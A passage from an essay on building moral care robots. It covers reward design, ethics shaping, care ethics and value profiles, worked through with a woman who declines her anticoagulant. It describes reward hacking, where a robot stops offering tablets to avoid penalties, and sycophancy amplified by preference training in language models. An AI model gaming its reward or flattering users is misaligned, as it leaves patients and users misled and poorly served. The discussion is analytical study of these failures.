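| Tuesday | The robot reminds her and she takes the tablet | -0.5 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.5) | Reminding: 1.25 |
| Wednesday | The robot reminds her, she declines again, and it is about to accept | 1.25 + 0.5 × (-1 + 0.9 × 0.5 - 1.25) | Reminding: 0.35 |

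On Wednesday the reminder earns -1, as on Monday, but the calculation now also includes 0.9 × 0.5 for the acceptance that comes next. The reward for one action thus gradually raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it.

The estimates fluctuate because the learning rate is high. Suppose the robot uses a lower rate over many mornings, and the woman takes her tablet after half of the reminders. The estimate for reminding then settles near 1.45, which is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (-1 + 0.9 × 1). Accepting her refusal immediately is worth 1, so the robot learns to remind her once and accept if she refuses again.

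The next table shows what the robot learns if the designer changes only the reward for accepting a refusal.

| Reward for accepting | Value of reminding first | Value of accepting at once | Value of notifying at once | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.35 | 3 | 0 | Accepts at once |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1 | 0 | Reminds once, then accepts |
| -1 | 1 | -1 | 0 | Reminds once, then notifies the nurse |

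The woman, the tablet and her chance of taking it are the same in all three rows. When the reward for respecting her refusal falls below about 1.8, the robot no longer accepts the refusal straight away, and when it falls below 0, the robot starts reporting her. The robot works out how to earn the most reward, but a person chose how large the reward for respecting a refusal should be. A top-down designer makes the same judgment when ranking autonomy against health, but it is harder to notice as a number in a reward function.

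Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, classify methods partly by where this judgment comes from. They count inferring a reward from human behaviour as fully bottom-up, but deriving one from a moral theory as hybrid.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 papers that put ethics into the reward and eight that change the policy instead. For most of the algorithms reviewed, researchers did not explain who had decided what was right.

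### What researchers have trained so far

Wu and Lin wanted to spare designers from writing a reward for every moral consideration. They assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. A designer could therefore write a reward for the task alone and add a correction based on ordinary human behaviour. Wu and Lin call this method ethics shaping.

The correction compares the machine's probability of taking an action with people's. If the machine is more likely than people to do something that people hardly ever do, it receives a penalty. If it is less likely than people to do something that they nearly always do, it receives a bonus. Otherwise there is no correction. The size of the correction depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

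In one of three experiments on ethics shaping, a simulated robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk, with 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. The robot earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step, so the babies do not affect its task reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, and a robot trained only on the task has no reason to prefer one that avoids stepping on a baby. With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and the extra tasks did not noticeably slow its learning. In two driving simulations that used the same method, the car hit fewer injured cats and rescued more old people with dementia from traffic, with little difference in collisions.

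The robot even comforted more babies than the people it learned from, who were also simulated. Wu and Lin generated the simulated people's movements from random walks that followed two rules with a probability of 0.95: avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can learn rules from behaviour without seeing them written down, but it doesn't test the assumption that real behaviour is ethical enough to learn from.

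Stenseke's experiment used virtues instead. He simulated 100 agents that live on an island and cross bridges to find food. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent risks its own life to save it. Agents can also lie about where the food is or refuse to share it. Each agent has levels of courage, generosity and honesty, each between -1 and 1. For example, it attempts a rescue only if its courage exceeds the strength of the current. A reward then strengthens or weakens the virtue that produced the action.

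Stenseke tried several rewards over 1,000 simulated days, repeating each experiment ten times, and compared the death rates with that of a population that could evolve but not learn. The death rate was 24% higher with a selfish reward and 25% lower with one that combined selfish and selfless aims. Rewarding agents for earning praise and avoiding blame lowered it by only 10%, partly because praise encouraged them to attempt reckless rescues and give away food they needed.

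He also let agents copy the virtues of others who had pursued the same goal more successfully. This slightly helped the agents with combined aims, but it raised the selfish agents' death rate to 66% above the baseline, because copying a role model makes things worse if the standard for choosing one is bad.

Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, studied what happens when moral standards change after training has begun. They simulated a small electricity grid where households, offices and a school learn how much power to use, store, buy and give away. Their algorithm, QSOM, groups similar situations together and similar actions together, then keeps one Q estimate for each pairing. The version they tested had 144 types of situation and nine types of action. Many learning programs make smaller adjustments over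 time, but QSOM keeps its learning rate constant so that it can go on adapting.

In the hardest test, the reward at first counted only how well the agents avoided overconsumption. It added fairness after 2,000 steps and the agents' own comfort after 6,000. Across four versions of the grid, QSOM's average score ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. A variant called QDSOM scored between 0.77 and 0.86, and DDPG, a standard algorithm based on neural networks, between 0.71 and 0.82.

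A care robot also needs to adapt, since a woman who at first guards her privacy may later want the nurse to know about every missed dose. QSOM adapted well, but only to new rewards that the researchers had written. Someone would still have to notice that the woman had changed her mind and alter the robot's reward.

All three experiments were simulations and none was about care, which is typical of the field. Vishwanath and colleagues found many grid worlds, and two papers on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong. One of the few examples close to care concerned patients' consent to treatment. It is hard to say which method works best, because research teams rarely used the same test and usually compared an ethical program with one that had no ethics.

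### Whose conduct should the robot copy?

Any training set reflects a choice about which people to include. *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* (Boyles, 2024) draws on the researcher Seth Baum, who identifies three decisions designers must make when they build a machine's ethics from many people's views: whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them.

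Suppose a care agency wants to train a robot to respond to refusals. It could record its nurses, or ask old people which responses they found helpful. It could use what carers did on a busy morning, or what they later said they should have done. Choosing among these sources is hard, and combining the results is no easier. If half the carers never repeat a reminder and the other half repeat it four times, a robot that matches the average will repeat it twice, which no carer at the agency would do.

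Stenseke doubts that a machine trained by imitation can only be as good as the person it copies, because students sometimes surpass their teachers and people can learn from bad examples how not to behave. But to learn from a bad example, the learner must know that it is bad, and a recording of a carer at work does not include that information.

Boyles makes a more fundamental objection, based on David Hume's claim that we cannot conclude from facts alone what ought to be the case. A bottom-up machine collects facts about how people behave. Boyles argues that if it concludes from these facts that it should behave the same way, its apparent moral judgment has no proper basis.

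A strong objection to training on ordinary behaviour is that people sometimes behave badly. Chaput and colleagues question Wu and Lin's assumption on similar grounds, since people sometimes drive too fast or act out of spite. In a care home where hurried staff hide tablets in jam, a robot trained on typical behaviour would learn to do the same.

Ethics shaping could also discourage unusually good behaviour. Suppose carers almost never stay longer than ten minutes, and a robot sits for an hour with a frightened woman. The robot receives a penalty because the formula measures only how rare an action is, not whether it is kind or cruel.

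Hume's point is a weaker objection when people choose the examples because they judge them to be good. The designers then supply the "ought", and the machine only has to generalise from it. A robot that does this well may not be making moral judgments of its own in Boyles's sense, but the woman would still benefit from its behaviour. The designers have to defend their choice of examples, just as top-down designers have to defend their principles.

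### Rare dangers

Even well-chosen examples may include few emergencies. Suppose one refusal in 1,000 is an early sign of a stroke, because the woman is suddenly confused and cannot say what she means. A robot that accepts every refusal would still agree with good carers 99.9% of the time. Designers can add simulated emergencies or attach a large penalty to missing one, but only for dangers they think of, which is also the main weakness of written rules. A robot that follows a written rule will at least behave as specified in the cases the rule covers, whereas Tennant and colleagues list the lack of any guarantee among the disadvantages of bottom-up learning.

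They also list reward hacking, in which a machine earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. If a care robot loses points whenever the woman refuses a tablet, it can avoid the loss by not offering her any. If it gains points whenever a tablet leaves the box, it earns the same reward whether she swallows the tablet or puts it in a drawer. In both cases the robot is doing what the reward encourages, so it has not malfunctioned.

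### Practising on frail people

Reinforcement learning also requires a machine to try actions that may turn out badly. A common method is to take a random action one time in ten. With three possible actions and one refusal a day, about 24 times a year the robot would choose an action that it currently rates as worse than another. This is harmless in a video game, but in the woman's home the robot might report her to the nurse for no reason or ignore a dangerous refusal.

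Misselhorn has three objections to using bottom-up systems in practice. First, the approach is hard to operationalise, or turn into something people can build and measure. It is difficult to say exactly when a system has acquired the capacity for moral learning or how it will develop, and no single component contains its moral abilities. Second, such a system could endanger users because its behaviour is hard to predict and explain. Third, she thinks people are less likely to accept its decisions if nobody can reconstruct how it reached them. She concludes that bottom-up approaches belong only in narrowly confined and strictly controlled laboratory conditions.

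Supporters can reply that training should happen in the laboratory anyway. Designers can train a robot in simulation, stop it from learning, test it on thousands of new cases and only then send it to somebody's home. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) suggest training agents in role-playing games. In *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer who checks documents day after day, and it becomes clear only later why small decisions matter morally. A game like this could suit a virtue-based approach, because the machine would develop habits through repeated choices instead of solving isolated dilemmas.

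Simulation removes the danger of early mistakes, and testing partly answers the objection about operationalisation, since designers can measure how often the robot agrees with good carers. But the simulated patient has to resemble the real one. In the worked example, the woman took her tablet after half of the reminders. If the real woman does so only one time in five, the value of reminding her falls from 1.45 to 0.52. Accepting immediately is still worth 1, so the robot should leave her alone. A robot that had stopped learning would keep reminding her every morning because the simulator's designers overestimated how often she would take her tablet when reminded.

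Letting the robot continue to learn in her home would correct the error but mean experimenting on her again. Designers can limit the harm by forbidding some actions even during training, an approach that Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik classify as safe reinforcement learning. The robot could then vary the timing of its reminders but never skip a report the woman had asked for. Those limits are written rules, so the method is no longer purely bottom-up.

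Misselhorn's objection about acceptance still applies. If the woman asks why the robot told the nurse, the answer "because this action had the highest estimate" would be true but useless to her. Human carers cannot always explain their judgment either, but she can question them, and they can apologise or change their minds.

### Why approval teaches flattery

The most convenient reward for a care robot would be the approval of the person it looks after. She could show it by pressing a button, smiling or saying thank you. This seems respectful, since it lets her decide what counts as good care. It also requires no experts.

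However, people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. Suppose the woman says that she has already taken her anticoagulant when she has not. She likes being agreed with and may be annoyed if corrected, so a robot that learns from her reactions will tend to agree. It will also accept her refusals, whether she has made an informed decision or mistaken the tablet for a vitamin, because she is pleased either way.

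Researchers have studied this problem most closely in language models, the programs behind chatbots, where they call it sycophancy. Developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a second program to predict those choices and use its predictions as a reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this process can magnify a bias in people's choices. In their analysis, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

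Suppose that before this training, a model agrees with a user's false statement 30% of the time. People prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.2. After training, the model will agree about 54% of the time if β is 5, and about 76% of the time if β is 10. The increase is much smaller when the original model hardly ever agrees with the falsehood. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they considered.

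The problem has also affected products. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for designing language models around people's wellbeing, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 report that traced such a change to giving too much weight to short-term preferences. *Position* also describes conversations in which users voiced fear or doubt about what they were experiencing, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. A lonely person with early dementia could easily have such a conversation with a care robot.

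*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people's taste for agreement is weaker than this account might imply. It examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the gap was only 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

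When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, people voting on a public website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while participants in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How safe approval is as a signal therefore depends on who is asked and how.

The researchers also trained a small model with an automated judge in place of human raters. They selected values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge favour flattery. When the judge's instructions emphasised these values, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the instructions played them down. In a separate test of 14 models, they found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Designers want a care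 robot to be supportive and to know the person it looks after, but both qualities may make it more likely to tell her what she wants to hear.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Designers of a care robot could also ask for approval later. They could ask the woman a week afterwards, once the nurse has explained what the tablet does, whether the robot was right to accept her refusal, instead of recording whether she smiled at the time. Such answers would be much rarer than smiles, so the robot would need far longer to learn from them.

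## Does the ethics of care favour learning over principles?

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from relationships, needs and attention to the particular person. Its supporters doubt that people act well by applying impartial rules. The best-known method for designing robots based on care ethics involves no machine learning, although this doubt seems to favour bottom-up design. Pirni and colleagues want the robot to learn, but they also give it two principles.

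### Why care ethicists distrust impartial rules

The ethics of care grew out of a dispute about moral maturity. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people's moral reasoning on a scale with universal principles at the top. In one of his test questions, people had to decide whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford that might save his dying wife.

In her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, Carol Gilligan compared the answers of two eleven-year-olds. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy wondered whether Heinz could borrow the money or talk to the chemist, and worried about what would happen to his wife if he went to prison. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought Amy was reasoning well about a different question, namely how these people could keep caring for one another.

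Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, argued that ethics starts from the relation between a carer and the person cared for. She held that caring is incomplete until that person receives it as care. The philosopher Virginia Held sees care as an emotional and reflective commitment. As Pirni and colleagues report, she takes mothering as a model but denies that care is an instinct. In her view, people learn care by practice and correct their first sympathetic impulses by talking to the person they are trying to help.

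These writers think principles are too general to settle a case, but more detailed rules wouldn't fully answer their objection. A rule that covered every refused tablet would still treat the 82-year-old as one of many interchangeable patients, when she may need somebody who notices that she isn't herself today. Impartial theories also tend to assume that people are separate and self-sufficient, although everybody depends on others in childhood and illness, and most people do again in old age.

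Attention to one person can be unfair to others. A nurse with six visits to make before lunch cannot simply follow her sympathy for the first patient. The philosopher Michael Slote replies that people can extend empathy to those who are far away by imagining what they feel. That helps with neglect of distant people, but the nurse still has to divide her morning among six patients, and she probably needs something like a rule to do that.

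### What good care involves

The political theorist Joan Tronto gave care ethics the structure that robot designers use. She and Berenice Fisher defined care broadly, to include all the work people do to maintain themselves and their surroundings so that they can live well. In 1993 Tronto divided care into four phases, each requiring a particular moral quality. In 2013 she added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which the citizens of a democratic society share the work of care.

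| Phase | What happens | Quality it demands | In the case of the declined tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone notices a need | Attentiveness | Hearing that her "no" sounds different from yesterday's |
| Taking care of | Someone accepts the job of meeting it | Responsibility | Settling whether the robot, the nurse or the daughter follows it up |
| Caregiving | Someone does the work | Competence | Explaining the right tablet, in words she can follow |
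| Care-receiving | The person responds, and the carer judges whether the care has worked | Responsiveness | Finding out that the tablet makes her dizzy |
| Caring with | Citizens take part in one another's care | Trust and solidarity | Knowing that a nurse will come if she asks for one |

Tronto requires carers to be competent, so her theory is about more than warm feelings. She would not let carers excuse bad work by pointing out that they had followed a professional code. She also concedes that care involves conflict, and that telling people to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive will not resolve it.

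### Designing a robot from a care practice

In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, Aimee van Wynsberghe (2016) proposes care-centred value-sensitive design. This method combines Tronto's phases of care with value-sensitive design, in which the makers of a computer system consider human values throughout their work. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* calls van Wynsberghe's method arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots.

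The method applies only to what van Wynsberghe counts as a care practice. The activity must respond to a need, and the one who needs care must take part intentionally. A milking robot qualifies because the cow walks over to have the pressure in her udder relieved, but a cucumber-picking robot does not, because a cucumber cannot indicate that it is ready. Helping a woman with her tablets easily meets both conditions.

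The work has six steps. Van Wynsberghe's slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context* apply the same kind of analysis to lifting a patient out of bed in a nursing home:

1. **Observe the practice without the robot.** A nurse raises the patient with a mechanical lift and a remote control, then lowers her into a chair.
2. **Analyse its values.** The nurse does not touch the patient, who hangs too high for eye contact, and the nurse's attention goes to the remote control. The lift handles the weight competently but cannot tell how the patient is responding, so the nurse has to.
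3. **Describe the robot.** Van Wynsberghe considers two. RI-MAN, from Japan's Riken institute, lifts the patient by itself. HAL is an exoskeleton that takes part of the weight while a person does the lifting.
4. **Describe the practice with the robot in it.** RI-MAN takes over everything. With HAL, the nurse and the patient can attend and respond to each other, while the nurse and the machine share the physical work and the responsibility.
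5. **Compare.** With RI-MAN, the patient learns to trust a machine instead of a nurse. She may then be less willing to trust the nurse with her symptoms or to take her medicine.
6. **Recommend.** Van Wynsberghe favours HAL in hospitals and nursing homes, and leaves room for a different judgement about RI-MAN in someone's own home.

The comparison in the fifth step connects lifting with the declined tablet, which an assessment of safety and speed alone would not do. But the claim that patients lifted by RI-MAN will trust their nurses less is a prediction. The opposite is also plausible, because a nurse who no longer strains her back lifting people might have more time to talk to them.

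Designers can also use the method before a robot exists. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) describes a hypothetical "wee-bot" for children having chemotherapy. Nurses collect the children's urine for testing, often without time to put on protective clothing, although toxins in the urine can pass through skin. The wee-bot would travel to the child's room and wait for a nurse to confirm her own presence. It would then take the sample from the toilet or waste bin and return to the nurse, who would decide whether to send it to the laboratory. The robot would handle the dangerous collection, while the nurse would still see the child and be responsible for the result.

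Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that some people regard being lifted as mere transport and would prefer a machine to a person. They think that competent old people should generally make this choice for themselves at home, though a nursing home may need stricter limits. They also discuss a competent person who asks a lifting robot to drop him over a balcony. The robot may refuse, as a human helper who respected his autonomy would.

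### Bottom-up ethics without machine learning

Pirni and colleagues discuss van Wynsberghe's method as a bottom-up approach. The term is ambiguous here, because her ethical inquiry begins with what nurses and patients do at the bedside, but human designers do the observing, comparing and judging, and the robot learns nothing. The wee-bot would wait for the nurse because somebody had programmed it to wait, so its morality is operational, like that of the child-safety lock. Van Wynsberghe says that she is concerned with the ethics of designers, users, regulators and policy makers, not that of the robots.

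Even the ethical inquiry is only partly bottom-up, because designers arrive on the ward with Tronto's four qualities already chosen. In her slides, van Wynsberghe describes a "top-down approach" that runs from the World Health Organization's values, such as patient satisfaction, through nursing homes' mission statements to Tronto's qualities, such as attentiveness. Designers learn from the visit what attentiveness involves on that ward, but the visit does not determine whether attentiveness matters.

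A designer can therefore fully accept care ethics and still build a robot that only follows fixed instructions. Someone who wants the robot itself to learn needs a further argument, and an attempt to use van Wynsberghe's method at a company suggests one.

In 2024, *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported that no known empirical study had followed the method. For his Delft thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) then tried it at the Dutch company Heemskerk Innovative Technology, on a wheeled robot that has to pass people in corridors. He found that the method goes from describing a robot to evaluating it, with no step for building it. Engineers and care staff also meant different things by the same words. One engineer described attentiveness as a sensor that raises an alarm when a patient leaves the bed, while a care worker described it as the feeling that something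 is moving along with you.

Landuyt found moral choices in software that he had adapted from other researchers. The program gave a weight of 11 to keeping a consistent course around people and 2 to making progress towards the destination. These weights were written into the code, and nobody could change them through the robot's settings. He concludes that politeness mattered 5.5 times as much as efficiency in the robot's decisions. That comparison is too simple, because the effect of a weight also depends on the units of whatever it multiplies, but he is right that somebody had made a moral trade-off without recording it as one.

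He then asked 20 people to compare this program with a standard one that keeps its line and stops when someone blocks the way. In the hospital, people preferred the standard robot and found the yielding one erratic. In the care home, they preferred the robot that curved around residents, and some thought the standard robot was failing to respond when it stopped and waited. The group was small, and only two of the 20 represented users. Still, a designer who had studied the hospital carefully would have built the wrong robot for the care home. Landuyt recommends separate settings for each place. Another remedy is to let the robot adjust once it arrives.

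### Principles that give a direction

Pirni and colleagues propose a robot that treats people's approval as a reason to repeat an action and their disapproval as a reason to change. They call this capacity "synthetic sensitivity" and compare it to the way people learn morality. David Hume and Adam Smith thought that the wish for other people's esteem does much to make us behave well. A robot has no such wish, but programmers can make it respond to praise and blame as though it did. Pirni and colleagues think a robot can become moral only by dealing with real people, not by training in simulation.

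They add principles because a robot has no character. A kind person already tends to notice when someone needs help, whereas a robot that started with only a sensitivity to praise would have to learn this. The principles give it a starting disposition and let its makers limit what it does.

Pirni and colleagues want these principles to be "orientative" rather than binding, an idea they take from Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that scientists should look for ever more unified explanations of nature, although no experience could show them that they had found a complete one. The idea of a complete explanation guides research without being a factual claim, and an orientative principle is meant to guide conduct in a similar way.

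The rule "do not open the curtains while she is undressed" is binding. The robot either obeys it or breaks it, and an onlooker can tell which. Respecting a woman's autonomy, by contrast, is an ongoing aim. The robot can further it by explaining what a tablet is for, asking before ringing her daughter and waiting while she finds her glasses, but no single instruction covers all these actions. What counts as progress depends on the people and the situation.

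The two principles are autonomy and vulnerability. For Pirni and colleagues, an autonomous person acts on principles that she could imagine everyone else affected accepting, rather than simply doing what she likes. Her autonomy therefore includes concern for theirs. By vulnerability, they mean the dependence on others that all people share, including the nurse and the daughter, and not only the frailty of the ill.

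Pirni and colleagues give neither principle priority, even in extreme conflicts. They regard the two as complementary, since people become able to run their own lives only with others' support. For this reason they deny that adding principles makes their approach top-down. They describe it as a revision of the bottom-up approach and also class it as a hybrid.

### Two equal principles and one tablet

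Having both principles helps when the woman declines her anticoagulant. A robot guided only by autonomy might accept her refusal at once, and one that considered only her vulnerability might call the nurse. A robot guided by both has a reason to look for a better response, such as explaining the tablet and asking why she objects to it.

Some invented scores show how much this helps the robot choose, though Pirni and colleagues do not use scores themselves. Each option gets 0 to 3 points for how well it serves each principle.

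| Option | Autonomy | Vulnerability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the reminder | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Explain the tablet and ask what is wrong | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept the refusal | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Notify the nurse without asking her | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Explaining scores higher than repeating the reminder on both autonomy and vulnerability, so the robot can rule out repeating the reminder without ranking the two principles. It cannot rule out any other option this way, because accepting scores highest on autonomy and notifying scores highest on vulnerability. Explaining is the best option only if the robot may add the two scores together.

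Now suppose the robot has explained the tablet, and she understands the danger but still declines and does not want the nurse to know. The robot has nothing left to explain, and accepting her refusal and notifying the nurse have three points each. If a designer gives notifying a fourth point because a missed dose could cause a stroke, the robot notifies the nurse. If the designer gives accepting the fourth point because she is competent and has made up her mind, the robot accepts her refusal. The principles are called equal, but the designer still ranks them through the scores. Without scores, the robot has two good options and no reason to choose one over the other.

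Redefining autonomy as relational does not help much either. On that view, the woman should consider the daughter who would have to nurse her if she had a stroke. Perhaps she should, but it does not follow that a robot may report her if she doesn't.

### Correction by the person receiving care

Pirni and colleagues would probably answer that the robot does not have to be right the first time. They admit that it may misapply its principles, and expect it to correct itself based on how the people around it react. For example, if it tells the nurse and the woman is furious, it should ask her next time. If it accepts her refusal and she later says she wishes it had argued, it should try harder.

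Learning from mistakes is sensible for many small matters. A day without a statin does no harm, so a robot that misjudges a refusal can safely learn from the mistake. This approach also fits Tronto's fourth phase of care, in which a carer cannot tell how good her care is until she sees how the person responds.

Learning from her reactions works badly when the mistake is serious, however. If accepting the refusal leads to a stroke, her disapproval comes too late. Most missed doses will have no visible effect, so the robot might accept 30 refusals, receive 30 pleasant replies and learn to keep accepting them. Her approval can also teach the robot to flatter her.

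Another question is whose reactions should count. Pirni and colleagues refer to the people the robot interacts with, which would include the nurse. She may disapprove when the robot accepts a refusal without telling her, while the woman disapproves of every report. To learn from both, the robot must weight their reactions relative to each other. Giving more weight to the woman's reactions will usually favour autonomy over protection, and giving more to the nurse's will usually do the reverse. The robot therefore acquires a priority between principles, which Pirni and colleagues wanted to avoid, even though nobody decided that it should have one.

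Smith saw a version of this difficulty in people. He distinguished the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it, and thought that a mature person asks how an impartial spectator would judge her conduct. Synthetic sensitivity gives a robot a substitute for the desire for praise. The robot's only possible substitute for the desire to deserve praise is the two principles, which do not specify when praise is undeserved.

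A more promising version would treat the woman's response as evidence about her needs instead of as a reward. Tronto's "responsiveness" covers much more than approval. If the woman thanks the robot and then holds on to the furniture as she crosses the room, her dizziness is also a response to her care, and a good carer would ask whether the tablets are causing it. Designers would have to tell the robot which signs to look for and what they might indicate, so the robot would rely more on medical knowledge and less on her approval.

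### Can a machine without feelings care?

Many care ethicists would object to any attempt to build a moral care robot. If care requires compassion, a machine that feels nothing cannot provide care, even if it performs its tasks well. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care*, a 2021 review, reports one such argument by Robson, who draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to conclude that robots cannot be moral agents, however advanced the technology becomes, and therefore cannot care.

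Recent researchers make similar arguments. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, cites Montemayor's view that true empathy requires consciousness, a body and mutual vulnerability. Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, start from the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson's view that caring is a compassionate response to another person's suffering. They argue that a robot can follow rules that protect a patient's privacy without recognising her as someone whose dignity matters.

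The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that current robots have no emotions, but thinks that appearing to have them may be enough. A robot might learn to appear moved by others and fully moral. He points out that human morality relies on appearances as well. The woman can only judge her nurse's compassion by his face, his tone and whether he comes back when he said he would. Pirni and colleagues adopt this reply and propose synthetic sensitivity as a way to produce the appearance.

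Coeckelbergh is right that people never check each other's feelings directly. But a nurse's concerned manner is usually a sign that he is attentive in ways that matter to the patient. If he is worried about her, he will probably notice a bruise that is not in the care plan and mention it to a colleague after his shift. If engineers have programmed a robot's concerned voice separately from its ability to detect bruises, the voice is no evidence that it can detect them. The robot's apparent concern may comfort the patient, but it gives her no good reason to rely on the robot in a situation its designers did not foresee.

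Kimani's example of a person with dementia shows how the appearance of care can mislead carers too. A robot detects the patient's agitation and responds with soothing sounds and movements until the patient is calm. This looks like good care, but nobody has done the work of being with the patient. Carers may not have discovered the cause of the agitation, such as a painful hip.

Kimani argues that machines change each of Tronto's phases of care. Attentiveness becomes sensing, responsibility becomes oversight, competence becomes optimisation and responsiveness becomes adaptive feedback. Adaptive feedback is a fair description of synthetic sensitivity. The argument is conceptual and not based on a study of patients, so it cannot show how much people lose by these changes. A lonely woman may well prefer a sensor to having nobody. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe also note Sharkey's point that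 robots, unlike human carers, are never rude from overwork.

The objection is also compatible with many uses of care robots. In the undemanding sense, an artificial moral agent only has to take moral considerations into account, which it can do without caring about anyone. Andtfolk and Estman themselves welcome robots that handle routine tasks, improve safety and support patients' autonomy, as long as people keep the responsibility and the relationship with patients.

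At eight in the morning, though, the robot may be alone with the woman when she declines her tablet. On Andtfolk and Estman's view, it should then make human care easier later. If it just soothes her and drops the subject, nobody will learn why she declined. It could instead ask whether the nurse may ring her about the dizziness so that, if she agrees, she can talk to someone who is able to care about her answer.

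## Can a robot learn how each person weighs shared values?

Care ethicists want carers to attend to the particular person in their care. A robot can do this only if its designers decide what it should find out about that person and how it should use what it learns. In Misselhorn's hybrid design for elder care, the designers fix a list of values that matter in care, and the robot learns from the person it cares for how much each value matters to that person.

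A robot can learn a lot about a person without learning anything about her values. Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, a household robot proposed in 2005, would start with a questionnaire about its user's illnesses, her family's illnesses and her habits. It would then track her pulse, blood pressure and temperature, learn how changes in her home affect them, and choose the actions it predicted would most improve her wellbeing. The Utilibot might detect an approaching stroke, but it would never ask whether she minds the constant monitoring. In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), Misselhorn objects that Cloos does not raise the question of privacy.

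### Choosing the values

In Misselhorn's proposal, designers would begin by interviewing people in need of care to learn what matters to them. They would sort the answers using the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which measures how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. Under this theory, everyone is entitled to certain capabilities, including life, bodily health and integrity, the use of their mind and senses, and the chance to form their own idea of a good life.

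The approach suits a hybrid because it includes several values without converting them into a single quantity such as pleasure. Misselhorn adds that people value these capabilities differently at different ages and find it hard to predict how they will feel in old age. A 35-year-old engineer will therefore often be wrong about what an 82-year-old wants from a robot.

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, compiled a list of values from earlier research on social robots and ethics. They screened 734 records from 2006 to 2023 and kept 43 papers, 24 of them about healthcare. Their initial list includes autonomy, privacy, kindness, equality, honour and connectedness. A robot can often affect the same value for better or worse. For example, it can support connectedness by keeping someone company or putting her in touch with other people, but it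 can also reduce connectedness by replacing their visits.

Considering connectedness as a value could change what the robot should do when someone declines a tablet. If a woman sees nobody all week, a call from the nurse may be the best part of her day. A robot that weighed only health, autonomy and privacy would count the call as an intrusion.

However, this list cannot replace Misselhorn's interviews. Only 25 of the 43 papers included an empirical study, and all the authors worked in North America or Western Europe, so the list may be a poor fit for the owner of a Hyodol doll in South Korea. Experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology reviewed the list, but people who receive care did not.

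Evidence from users and staff, such as Landuyt's comparison of corridor robots, shows that preferences vary. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, cite a report about a hospital robot called TUG, which staff on a postnatal ward loved but staff on a cancer ward found rude and sometimes kicked. Such evidence reveals little about how people rank their values, and a designer couldn't use it to work out how much privacy an old woman would give up for her health.

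### From answers to weights

To learn how a person weighs shared values, Misselhorn would use short scenarios in which two values conflict. The method comes from experimental philosophy, in which researchers survey ordinary people about philosophical questions. During a training phase, the robot presents scenarios to its user, most simply as text, and asks what it should do. It uses her choices to build a value profile, a model of which values she holds and how she ranks them. She can also rate its decisions later, and the robot keeps adjusting the profile.

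Misselhorn does not specify the mathematics. The simplest method gives each person a weight for health (*h*), autonomy (*a*) and privacy (*p*), adding up to 1. In this invented example, the robot asks two questions:

- **If you have not moved from your chair for half an hour, should I check on you?** Checking scores 1 for health and -1 for autonomy, and leaving her alone scores the reverse. A yes means that *h* > *a*.
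- **Should I send your blood pressure to the clinic every day?** Sending it scores 1 for health and -2 for privacy, and not sending it scores 0 for both. A yes means that *h* > 2*p*.

The 82-year-old woman says no to both, and her neighbour says yes to both. Later, each declines the same anticoagulant, fully understanding the danger. The robot scores its three options the same way for both women.

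| Action | Health | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
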